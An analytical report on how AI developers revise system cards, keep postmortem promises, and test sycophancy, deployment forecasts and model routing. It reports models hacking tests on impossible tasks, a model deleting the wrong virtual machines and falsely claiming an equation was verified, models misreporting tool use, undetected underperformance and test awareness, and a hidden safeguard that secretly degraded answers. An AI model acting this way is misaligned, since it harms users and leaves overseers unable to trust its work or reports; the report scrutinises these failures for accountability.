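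OpenAI's report doesn't consistently identify which version of the older model it used for comparison. In its tests of health advice, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a single model labeled "GPT-5.5 Instant" and found a gain of 15.6 points on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians. In the safety tables, that label refers to the version before the May and June updates. If it means the same here, part of the gain may already have reached users with those updates. If it means the latest version, as OpenAI's general warning suggests, the whole gain came with GPT-5.6 Sol.

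The report's safety tables also omit the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI still offered in other products. Readers therefore can't use the tables to compare how the July and August versions handled self-harm or sexual content.

In October 2026, OpenAI compared updated versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna with both their September versions and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to 华尔街见闻, the October versions resisted long jailbreak attempts better than GPT-5.6 Sol but appeared slightly weaker than the September versions, though the margins of error largely overlapped. A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have shown only the improvement.

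## Corrections and later revisions to published system cards

Developers also edit system cards after publishing them. Anthropic and OpenAI list many of these edits in a revision log at the front of the card. It is unclear whether Google and xAI keep comparable logs.

The entries in a log vary greatly in importance, and their order doesn't help readers find the ones that matter. When Anthropic revised the card for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it listed a switch from British to American spelling before the change to a safeguard that had caused an outcry.

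### Five kinds of entry

| Kind of entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong number | Claude 4: new results for a test of reward hacking |
| Misattributed evidence | Claude Mythos Preview: a quote that came from another model |
| Reworded claim | GPT-6 Astra: new limits on what the alignment tests show |
| Added material | GPT-6 Astra: an appendix on agents that run on the model |
| Changed system | Claude Fable 5: a hidden safeguard becomes visible |

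Only a change to the system alters what users get.

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners, on 7 April 2026. A day later, it removed a quote attributed to Mythos Preview because an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had written it. The quote was in a section of examples that staff had picked to convey Mythos Preview's character, so it was invalid as evidence there, but no score depended on it.

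On the same day, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare. Anthropic said the card now reflected the latest version of Eleos's report, which suggests the original account was based on an older draft. The log doesn't include the earlier findings, so readers can't tell whether Eleos had become more or less concerned.

A system card can come to cover several products as developers add to it. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A customer who wants to know how OpenAI tested dots therefore has to look in the Astra card.

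### The Claude 4 correction

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) included an evaluation called "Claude Code Impossible Tasks", for which Anthropic wrote programming tasks that no model could solve honestly, for example because one of a task's tests contained a bug. A model that behaves well reports the problem instead of hacking the test. Anthropic ran the tasks with and without an extra instruction not to write the expected answers into the code and to speak up if a task was infeasible.

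The results are different in Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2025), dated 2 September. The last two rows below are calculated from the others.

| Share of tasks on which the model hacked | May 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, no extra instruction | 47% | 51% |
| Opus 4, with the instruction | 5% | 19% |
| Sonnet 4, no extra instruction | 45% | 51% |
| Sonnet 4, with the instruction | 10% | 7% |
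| Opus 4: the instruction cuts hacking by a factor of | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Sonnet 4: the instruction cuts hacking by a factor of | 4.5 | 7.3 |

A customer who relied on the May card would have expected Opus 4 to hack on one in 20 impossible tasks when given the instruction, but the corrected rate is almost one in five.

In May, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 "may be more steerable than Claude Sonnet 4", meaning that instructions change its behavior more. On the corrected figures, Sonnet 4 is more steerable. Anthropic didn't update the table's caption, so the September version still describes Opus 4 as the best performer with the instruction, which the new numbers contradict. The caption also still says the instruction reduced Opus 4's hacking "by over 9×".

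A headline figure is probably out of date as well. In both versions, Anthropic writes that Opus 4 hard-coded answers 67 percent less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, averaged across its tests. Anthropic doesn't explain the calculation, but averaging the six columns of its results table gives a reduction of 68 percent with the old numbers and 61 percent with the new ones. The same method comes within one percentage point of the published figure for Sonnet 4, so Anthropic probably used a similar one.

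Other conclusions still hold after the revision. Both models hacked far less than Sonnet 3.7, which did so on 80 percent of these tasks even with the instruction. The release decision also doesn't seem to have depended on this test. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards than Sonnet 4 because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it explains that decision the same way in both versions.

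Anthropic had already published the right numbers on 5 August in the addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, so for four weeks two of its documents contained different results for the same model. In a footnote to the revised card, the company said a larger sample caused the small changes in the runs without the instruction. It attributed the jump from 5 to 19 percent to "an error in the original number" but didn't describe the error, so readers can't judge whether it affected other results.

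### Claims that became narrower

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and revised its alignment section six days later. It clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, which matters because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training examples without behaving well in new situations. It also explained how one test related to an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

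In the same revision, OpenAI rewrote a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. The new text emphasizes more strongly that OpenAI counts only reasoning the model writes down. A model could presumably think about its graders without writing about them, so the measured rate may be too low. OpenAI also removed a chart "to reduce confusion". The log doesn't reproduce the chart, so readers who had relied on the chart can't tell whether it was wrong or just hard to read.

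Some outsiders thought OpenAI had claimed too much. *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls several of the card's claims unjustified, including one about Astra's inability to hide messages in its written reasoning. OpenAI doesn't mention outside criticism in the log, and it may have had other reasons for the revision.

Anthropic made similar edits to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publication, the company specified that its red-teaming had covered "one key component" of the system that monitors training, not the full system. It also narrowed a statement about future risks to cover only failures like those it had already found in Mythos Preview.

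Both companies described their edits as clarifications, which may be fair if the original text was only ambiguous. But testing one component supports a much weaker conclusion than testing a whole system, and nobody can judge whether Anthropic had claimed more than it had tested without seeing the old wording. The log lists no change to the overall risk rating, which is "very low, but higher than for previous models" in the revised report.

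### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with a system card of more than 300 pages. On page 13, Anthropic disclosed a safeguard against requests for help developing frontier language models, such as designing the chips or software that train them. According to the original text, which Willison (2026) quoted the next day, this safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

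Fable 5's visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity passed a risky request to an older model. With the hidden safeguard, Fable 5 would answer the request itself, but less well. AI researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects newsletter post, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, quoted the methods Anthropic listed, which included changing the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and giving the model a small amount of extra training.

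Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Critics feared the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would obstruct academic research.

A researcher whose request is openly refused can use another tool, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer without being told may believe it, or abandon a good idea because it seemed to fail. Outside testers could also underestimate what Fable 5 can do, because they would unknowingly be measuring a weakened model.

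Anthropic restricted this work to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some people to ignore them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the restriction. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, and a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand users' probing. Anthropic could also target a hidden safeguard more narrowly.

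This argument has some force, because someone who sees every refusal can reword a request until it gets through, and the developer then has to block a wider range of requests to stop them. But Anthropic had announced the safeguard in the card, so determined rivals knew to compare Fable 5's answers with those of other models. Ordinary users who had not read page 13 of the card were the most likely to be misled.

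Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff", it told WIRED, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals altogether. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, posted on LessWrong, calls the secrecy a serious mistake but considers the restriction itself legitimate.

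Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, revised on 11 June, explains that the company's apps now pass a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user. Through the API, Fable 5 blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Anthropic also admits that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Users may therefore see more mistaken interventions than they would with a narrower safeguard, but they can recognize them.

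Anthropic listed four edits connected with the reversal:

- It rewrote the description of the safeguard.
- It removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier version, because it was no longer relevant.
- It deleted the word "further" from a sentence about limits on deployment, because the safeguard no longer differed in kind from the others.
- It marked a discussion of the model's welfare as referring to the earlier version.

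These entries are precise about the text, but Anthropic never mentions in the log that the earlier safeguard was hidden from users. A reader who missed the controversy could easily take the change for a technical improvement. The log also omits the number of requests the hidden safeguard affected and the date each product stopped using it. Anthropic told developers that the change would roll out "starting this week", with part of the API to follow a few days later, so some customers may have read the new description before they had the new safeguard. The log lists no new test, so readers don't learn how often the visible version interferes with legitimate research.

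The episode is still good evidence that system cards are useful. Critics could object on the first day because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, and their objections changed the product.

### What a sufficient correction contains

When an edit affects a result, a safety claim or the system itself, a reader needs five things to understand it:

- **The old value or wording.** People who relied on it need to recognize what was wrong.
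- **The new value or wording.**
- **The cause.** A mistake in one table may be isolated, while a badly configured test could have distorted other results too.
- **The effect on the release decision.** The developer should state whether it would have decided differently, even if the answer is no.
- **Access to the old version.** Readers can then check for changes that the log leaves out.

Listed companies face comparable questions when they restate their accounts. A spelling correction obviously needs none of this.

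The table below applies the list to eight edits. Any footnote or post that a log entry refers to counts as part of the entry. "In the card" means readers have to find the new text themselves.

| Edit | Old | New | Cause | Effect on release | Old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, hacking rates | In part | Yes | In part | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, quote | No | Removed | Yes | No | No |
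| Claude Mythos Preview, Eleos findings | No | In the card | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8, token budget | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5, hidden safeguard | No | Yes | In a linked post | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5, risk rating | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, alignment section | No | Summary | In part | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, HealthBench | No | In the card | In part | No | No |

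No entry covers the edit's effect on the release decision or provides the earlier version. Most of these edits probably had no effect on the decision, and the developer could have confirmed that in one sentence.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has the clearest format, because its log prints the old and new wording side by side. The only entry, from 3 June 2026, replaces "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in a section on teams of agents. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes. A system with no token limit may score higher simply by doing more work, so the difference matters to anyone comparing results or estimating costs.

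The correction to Fable 5's risk rating shows why the reason for a change matters. On 25 June, in a further revision of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low". The company explained that the summary had not matched the detailed assessment, and the 11 June version supports this, since its body already had "very low". Without that explanation, the change would look as if Anthropic had become more confident two weeks after launch. In August, Anthropic raised its risk estimate because of new evidence.

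Another entry from 25 June corrects the description of BenchCAD, one of the capability tests. Anthropic had described a grading change that it had not yet made when it produced the published scores. The scores were unaffected, but readers were misinformed about how strict the grading was. The log entry seems to cite the wrong section, 8.15.4, since the table of contents lists BenchCAD under 8.16.4.

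OpenAI's HealthBench correction is much less informative. OpenAI attributes the new Astra scores to a "misconfiguration" but doesn't explain what was wrong or whether the scores rose or fell. In a blog review of the launch results, the company Vellum listed 63.4 points for Astra on HealthBench Professional and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the card originally contained the same Astra score, a three-point error would have been enough to create or hide Astra's whole lead.

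More detail about the original tests would help readers assess such corrections, because they can't work out how a misconfiguration might have affected a test without knowing its setup. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

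Anthropic could have met the whole list for Claude 4 in a few lines:

> **2 September 2025.** Impossible Tasks, with the instruction against hacking: Claude Opus 4 changes from 5% to 19%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 10% to 7%. Cause: [one sentence on the error]. Sonnet 4, not Opus 4, now responds better to the instruction, and we have corrected the caption. The release decision did not depend on this test. [Link to the May version]

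Writing the sentence about which model responds better would probably also have led someone at Anthropic to notice the outdated caption.

### Edits that a log can miss

A system card's change log can omit revisions, so a reader who checks only the log may miss new test results. The card for GPT-5.6 has a "Change log" heading with no entries under it, but its section on prompt injection contains a passage that OpenAI marked "Added August 3, 2026", 25 days after publication. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The added passage describes test attacks by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models.

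OpenAI's page for the GPT-5.5 system card has a note that records an update on 24 April 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company documents. The update added information about safeguards for the API.

Scores can also change outside the card. On 4 September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI had quietly raised some of Astra's evaluation results during an unusual delay to its launch announcement. The first entry in the card's log is dated 9 September and concerns alignment. If OpenAI changed the scores only in the announcement, it had no reason to list the changes in the card, but a customer comparing the two documents would still need to know about them.

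Outside trackers can detect edits, but they are not yet a good substitute for a log. ConductAtlas counted 251 changed sentences in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 on 14 July 2026. Many of the changes were to spacing, punctuation and page breaks, and the tracker found no apparent change to the safety findings. But it captured both versions as PDFs and doesn't show a text comparison, so readers have to trust its assessment. It also dates the update four days later than Anthropic's log does, perhaps because that was when it detected the new file.

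Preserved copies of earlier text are more useful. A third-party web copy of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) contains the 11 June text, including the mistaken "low" in the summary. Passages quoted by Willison and Lambert preserve the original description of the hidden safeguard. The May 2025 version of the Claude 4 card is on Anthropic's server, and readers can find the outdated caption by comparing the two files. But the revised card doesn't link to the older one, so they have to know that it exists and where to find it.

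### Findings made after launch

Developers also sometimes add new findings about a model to its card when the model itself hasn't changed. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI noted in the Astra card that it had updated some of its alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

A finding that weakened one of the card's main claims would be a harder test of how OpenAI handles corrections. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes the model as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". It also warns that Astra can underperform without being detected, but says the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

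If OpenAI later found that Astra also underperformed in ordinary work, without any such instruction, the warning would become more serious even though the model had not changed. Readers would also have more reason to question the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Customers deciding whether to use Astra are more likely to open its system card than to search OpenAI's other publications, so such a finding would belong in the card. A dated note beside the two statements, with a link to the new results, would warn customers and still preserve the card as a record of what OpenAI knew at launch, which OpenAI could reasonably want.

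## Whether developers kept the promises made in their postmortems

In May 2025, OpenAI published a list of promised changes after its GPT-4o update, and in September 2025, Anthropic published one after its serving bugs. Both lists are more than a year old, so readers can compare them with what each company has released since.

This comparison can show that a developer kept a promise but can rarely show that it broke one, because the developer may run a test before every release and never publish the result. OpenAI has also pointed out that outside evaluators generally can't see evidence from real conversations, because those are private.

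### Sycophancy tests since GPT-4o

OpenAI promised to make sycophancy evaluations part of its release process, and three months later it published some results in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company gave each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could provoke a bad answer, then scored the replies for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model scored 0.040.

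OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69 percent less common with the fast GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. The April 2025 A/B test did not include a measurement like this.

The card doesn't explain what a score of 0.145 means or how common sycophancy was before the improvement. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not with the version it had withdrawn. Running the new test on the withdrawn version would have shown whether the test could have caught the original fault. OpenAI may have done this, but the card doesn't include the result.

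OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. This probably made the model better, but it makes the test results less convincing, because a model can learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader recognizes. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on LessWrong, makes this point. It describes less blatant flattery as a large improvement for now, but raises the concern that such training will eventually produce flattery that people don't notice.

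The safety, health and hallucination sections of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards contain no sycophancy score. They do include tests of related harms, such as simulated conversations in which a user becomes emotionally dependent on the model. These tests cover some of the worst consequences of sycophancy but not its everyday form, such as praise for a bad business plan. OpenAI may still run the 2025 test internally, but readers can't tell from these sections whether Astra flatters people more or less than GPT-5 did.

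One result in the Astra card is indirectly relevant to sycophancy. OpenAI tests whether a second model can tell from Astra's written reasoning what influenced its answers. In some health questions, the patient's own opinion about the diagnosis shifts Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning makes the conclusion look independent. OpenAI treats this as a monitoring problem and doesn't give the size of the shift, which would have been useful evidence about sycophancy.

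### The other promises of May 2025

| Promise | Later public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior can block a launch | Blocking alignment tests before internal use of GPT-6 Astra | Partly shown |
| An opt-in alpha phase | Promised only "in some cases", so a launch without one wouldn't break the promise | Unclear |
| More weight for spot checks | Only testers' findings and the reasons for a launch could show this | Unclear |
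| Better A/B tests | Sycophancy measured for GPT-5, mental health and emotional reliance for GPT-5.1 | Kept at least twice |
| Better offline evaluations | New mental health tests, simulated conversations and deployment simulation | Kept |
| Better tests of the Model Spec | Tests of its principles for users under 18 | Partly shown |
| Notice of every update, with known limitations | Some updates only | Partly kept |

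The best evidence on the promise about blocking launches is a set of alignment tests that Astra models must pass before OpenAI's staff can use them widely as coding agents. OpenAI introduced these tests after a security incident involving Hugging Face. They show that bad behavior can block a model's wide use inside the company, but not that an irritating or flattering personality could block a public release.

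It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise with GPT-5.6 Sol. Before Sol's release in July 2026, OpenAI found that it went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5. In one case, Sol couldn't find three virtual machines that a user wanted to delete, so it ran destructive cleanup on three others without asking. In another, it wrote in a research draft that an equation had been verified, although it knew this was false. OpenAI released Sol anyway, noting that such behavior was still rare, and advised people to supervise its coding work. The release is compatible with OpenAI's promise to consider such problems formally, which didn't require it to stop every release that had one. But OpenAI didn't publish a rate of such behavior at which it would have held Sol back.

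OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, but later in the same post it wrote only that it would "try to communicate" subtle changes that can meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. This wording leaves OpenAI to judge which changes are meaningful.

OpenAI has included known limitations in its release notes for some updates but not others. For the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol, it put the weaker scores only in the safety report, so people who read just the release notes didn't get the explanation OpenAI had promised.

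### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's most ambitious new offline test is deployment simulation. Unlike the company's tests with deliberately hard prompts, it is meant to forecast how often a failure will occur in everyday use, by replaying ordinary conversations with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

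1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search these answers automatically for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have a grader model count each known kind of failure. The share of failing answers is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the results.

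If the grader finds 30 failures in 100,000 simulated answers, the forecast is 30 per 100,000. The researchers measure the error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 45 or 20 per 100,000, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

The method should easily detect a fault like the one in GPT-4o. In the invented A/B test described earlier, harmful validation rose from 100 to 500 cases per 100,000 chats, and a simulation of that size would easily reveal the rise if the grader checked for it. But the study's 20 categories cover only two of the more dangerous forms of sycophancy, reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional dependence.

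The search for new misbehavior might still find a fault that isn't being tracked. In a retrospective test, this search found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 Thinking used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

The study covers only the slower Thinking models, whereas GPT-4o was a fast chat model. It also excludes temporary chats and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If people tend to choose those options for sensitive subjects, the sample will contain too few of the conversations in which flattery does the most harm.

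### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's older tests on nine kinds of forbidden content over three model changes. In 13 cases, the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the older tests did so in 7. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not show any change. The real failure rate for extremism rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

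Over all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less accurate than assuming it would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The table shows three poor forecasts and one good one.

| Failures per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health (delusions, mania, paranoia) | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
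| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the model would misreport what its tools had done about three times as often. But it also predicted a slight drop in emotional reliance, which actually rose by a factor of 2.5. A manager who trusted that forecast would have been wrongly reassured about one of the harms that had made GPT-4o's sycophancy dangerous.

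Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the deployed software. The worst error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, and they believe they have since fixed the main cause. The simulation may also be weaker because the new model writes only one answer per conversation, while emotional dependence can build up over many. In early experiments, however, simulating several turns did not improve the forecasts much.

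The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the real rates. They therefore could not have fitted the new forecasts to the outcome, but those forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

The original forecasts did not clearly beat the older tests. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce an advantage as large as theirs about 13 percent of the time. That figure was 0.6 percent for the revised forecasts, but rose to 4.7 percent after the researchers corrected an error that had disadvantaged the older tests.

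### The forecasts in the GPT-5.6 card

By July 2026, OpenAI was using the method to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. It expected forbidden sexual content to rise by about 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of answers, and bad mental health responses to fall by about 40 percent, from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. It also expected Sol to misrepresent finished work about 30 percent less often and to conceal uncertainty 10 percent less often.

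OpenAI called a change significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10 percent of the time. It didn't adjust for the number of categories, so one or two of the forecast changes may be due to chance.

The card also gives a median error of 1.2 times for forbidden content and 1.5 times for misaligned behavior, such as deception. OpenAI got these figures by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and comparing the results with the model's real failure rates. They measure how faithfully the simulation reproduces a model already in use, not how accurate the forecasts are. A forecast for a new model has an additional source of error, because people may use the new model differently. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times for actual forecasts for earlier models, with the worst errors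 roughly ten times larger.

OpenAI published forecasts of GPT-5.5's failures in its system card, and comparing them with the real failures after release should have been a good public test. But OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 card that it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison, and promised to prioritize such checks in future cards. Changes like these are normal for a new method, but without the check, outsiders have to take the forecasts on trust. OpenAI could probably have avoided the problem by keeping the old measurement tools running for one more release.

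OpenAI did check one forecast. It had predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI staff used the model for coding, and it saw increases "of similar magnitude" in real internal use. It gave no figures for that comparison.

Eight weeks later, the safety and alignment sections of the Astra card contained no check of the GPT-5.6 forecasts and no new forecast for ChatGPT. OpenAI reported only a simulation of its staff's coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of these tasks, and Sol's in 2.8 percent. This weakens one of the method's main advantages, which is that models usually can't distinguish a replayed conversation from a real one. But Astra still received far fewer serious flags than Sol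 when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed this awareness.

OpenAI says deployment simulation has informed its "mitigations and deployment decisions", but in announcing the method it didn't identify any decision that changed as a result.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their predictions of which of two models would do better were right about 64 percent of the time. An independent group could add a sycophancy grader and compare each new model with the last, without waiting for OpenAI to publish a score.

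### Anthropic's promise of continuous tests

After its serving bugs of August 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on "true production systems", and better tools for investigating users' reports. In March 2026, users again noticed a decline before the company did, this time in Claude Code.

This may mean that the remedies failed. Customers would reasonably count Claude Code as a production system, and Anthropic had promised to improve its evaluations "across all platforms where we serve Claude". The best evidence is the instruction that limited the length of answers. It caused a small loss of quality, which more sensitive evaluations should help to detect, but Anthropic's pre-release tests missed it.

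But the remedies may have worked for the serving code, the part of the system they were designed for. Anthropic's example of what continuous tests should catch was the 2025 routing bug, which was a fault in that code. In 2026 Anthropic could "immediately confirm" that its API and serving code were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it had needed weeks to work out what was wrong with them. Continuous tests would make such a quick answer possible, but Anthropic didn't explain how it had reached it.

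The other two faults fit this second explanation better. Anthropic's tests had detected the loss from lower reasoning effort, and the company accepted it. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a continuous test that always started a new session would have missed it. The remedies were probably too narrow, and, at least for the length limit, Anthropic's evaluations were still not good enough.

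It is also unclear whether the promised tools made investigations faster. Anthropic took 30 days to fix the routing bug at its source and 8 days to undo the change that put foreign characters into answers. The 2026 bug lasted 15 days. The three bugs differed too much for these times to show a trend.

Anthropic did not say in the April 2026 postmortem whether the continuous tests were running or whether they covered Claude Code. That information would have settled much of the question of whether it kept its earlier promise. Its new promise to evaluate every change to Claude Code's system prompt does not cover the prompts on claude.ai.

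### xAI's published prompts

xAI's promise of May 2025 to publish Grok's system prompts is unusually easy to check. The company seems to have kept it for about six months, until the last published update that November.

It also promised that a team would watch for bad answers around the clock, but the faulty July update stayed live for 16 hours. The team may not have existed yet, or may have noticed the posts but lacked the authority to act.

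## Routing and the removal of older models at the 2025 GPT-5 launch

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, three months after promising to announce even subtle updates. That promise was hard to apply to GPT-5 because the product included a router that OpenAI had designed to keep changing. On launch day, OpenAI also began removing the older models that subscribers had been able to choose.

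### How the router chose a model

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. The router's choice depends on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needs, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, a smaller version of each model takes over.

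OpenAI wrote that the router was "continuously trained on real signals", including when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. If users who get a quick answer to a tax question often switch to the reasoning model and ask again, the router can learn to send tax questions there directly. But users switch only when they notice a poor answer, and a confident wrong answer may satisfy them. The ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy had a similar weakness. Measuring correctness should help, but OpenAI didn't explain how much weight it had. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture among the details OpenAI did not disclose.

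The router's choices affect safety as well as quality. In one of the card's jailbreak tests, on prompts about nonviolent crime, the fast model gave unsafe answers 6.6 percent of the time and the reasoning model 0.5 percent. If the router sent a random tenth of such prompts to the reasoning model, about 6.0 percent of answers would be unsafe, compared with 4.8 percent if it sent three tenths. Retraining the router to send three tenths instead of one tenth would therefore cut unsafe answers on this test by a fifth, and the opposite change would raise them by a quarter, without any change to either model.

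OpenAI had a good reason to choose models for its users. Willison (2025) explains in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that people previously had to choose between models with names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Many stayed with the default, GPT-4o, and missed a year of improvements. A router could give them a stronger model without their having to know which one to pick. The router also determines how much computing power OpenAI uses for each answer, so the company has a financial interest in which requests go to stronger models.

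OpenAI may have already used routing before GPT-5 and only become more open about it with that launch. Fortune (2025) quoted an interviewee who pointed out that outsiders don't know whether GPT-4 used routing too.

### When a component is meant to keep changing

A developer can't usefully announce every version of a continuously trained router. If OpenAI retrained its router daily and published a note for each version, it would publish 365 nearly identical notes a year.

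But OpenAI's staff still decide which models the router can choose from, which signals train it, which conversations get special treatment, and whether users can override it. Each of these decisions has a date and a reason, so the company could announce each one like any other update.

A report on results would be more useful when the router learns gradually. OpenAI could run the same few thousand prompts through the router every month and publish how many went to the reasoning model and how many answers were wrong. The prompts would have to stay the same because the reasoning model's share of live traffic would also rise if people asked harder questions. OpenAI would also need to compare each month's results with those of the launch version, not just the previous month's, to catch gradual drift.

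In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI scored each model separately on forbidden content, jailbreaks and factual errors. It did the same in November 2025, when it published safety scores for GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking and wrote that GPT-5.1 Auto would "continue to route each query". Neither set of scores shows how safely ChatGPT answered when it chose between the models.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

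OpenAI's notice of 7 August, which Willison quotes, lists eight models that the company would retire "when GPT-5 launches", including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. Old conversations would reopen in the closest equivalent, so a chat with GPT-4o would continue in GPT-5 and a chat with o3 in GPT-5 Thinking. Consumers lost the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. Enterprise customers had a transition period of about a week, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*, and the older models remained available through the API.

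In *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that customer support confirmed in writing on 22 June that no existing models would disappear after GPT-5's release. This is one person's account, and the support agent may not have known the launch plans.

The current GPT-5 entries in the ChatGPT release notes and the model release notes do not include the list of retired models. OpenAI wrote in the 12 August entry of the ChatGPT notes that GPT-4o "is back", but the notes now have no earlier entry explaining that it had been removed.

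The router also failed on launch day. On 8 August, Altman wrote on X that the "autoswitcher" had been out of service "for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He added that OpenAI was changing the router's "decision boundary" so that people would get the right model more often. He didn't say what caused the fault, exactly how long it lasted or how many people it affected. Presumably many hard questions went to the fast model, but he didn't confirm this.

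OpenAI never recorded the router fault in the ChatGPT release notes, where the only entry for 8 August concerns image generation. Someone who tried GPT-5 on its first day and relied on the notes would not have known that the system might have been broken when they used it. The fault also makes the first complaints about GPT-5 harder to interpret, because some users were probably reacting to it rather than to the new models.

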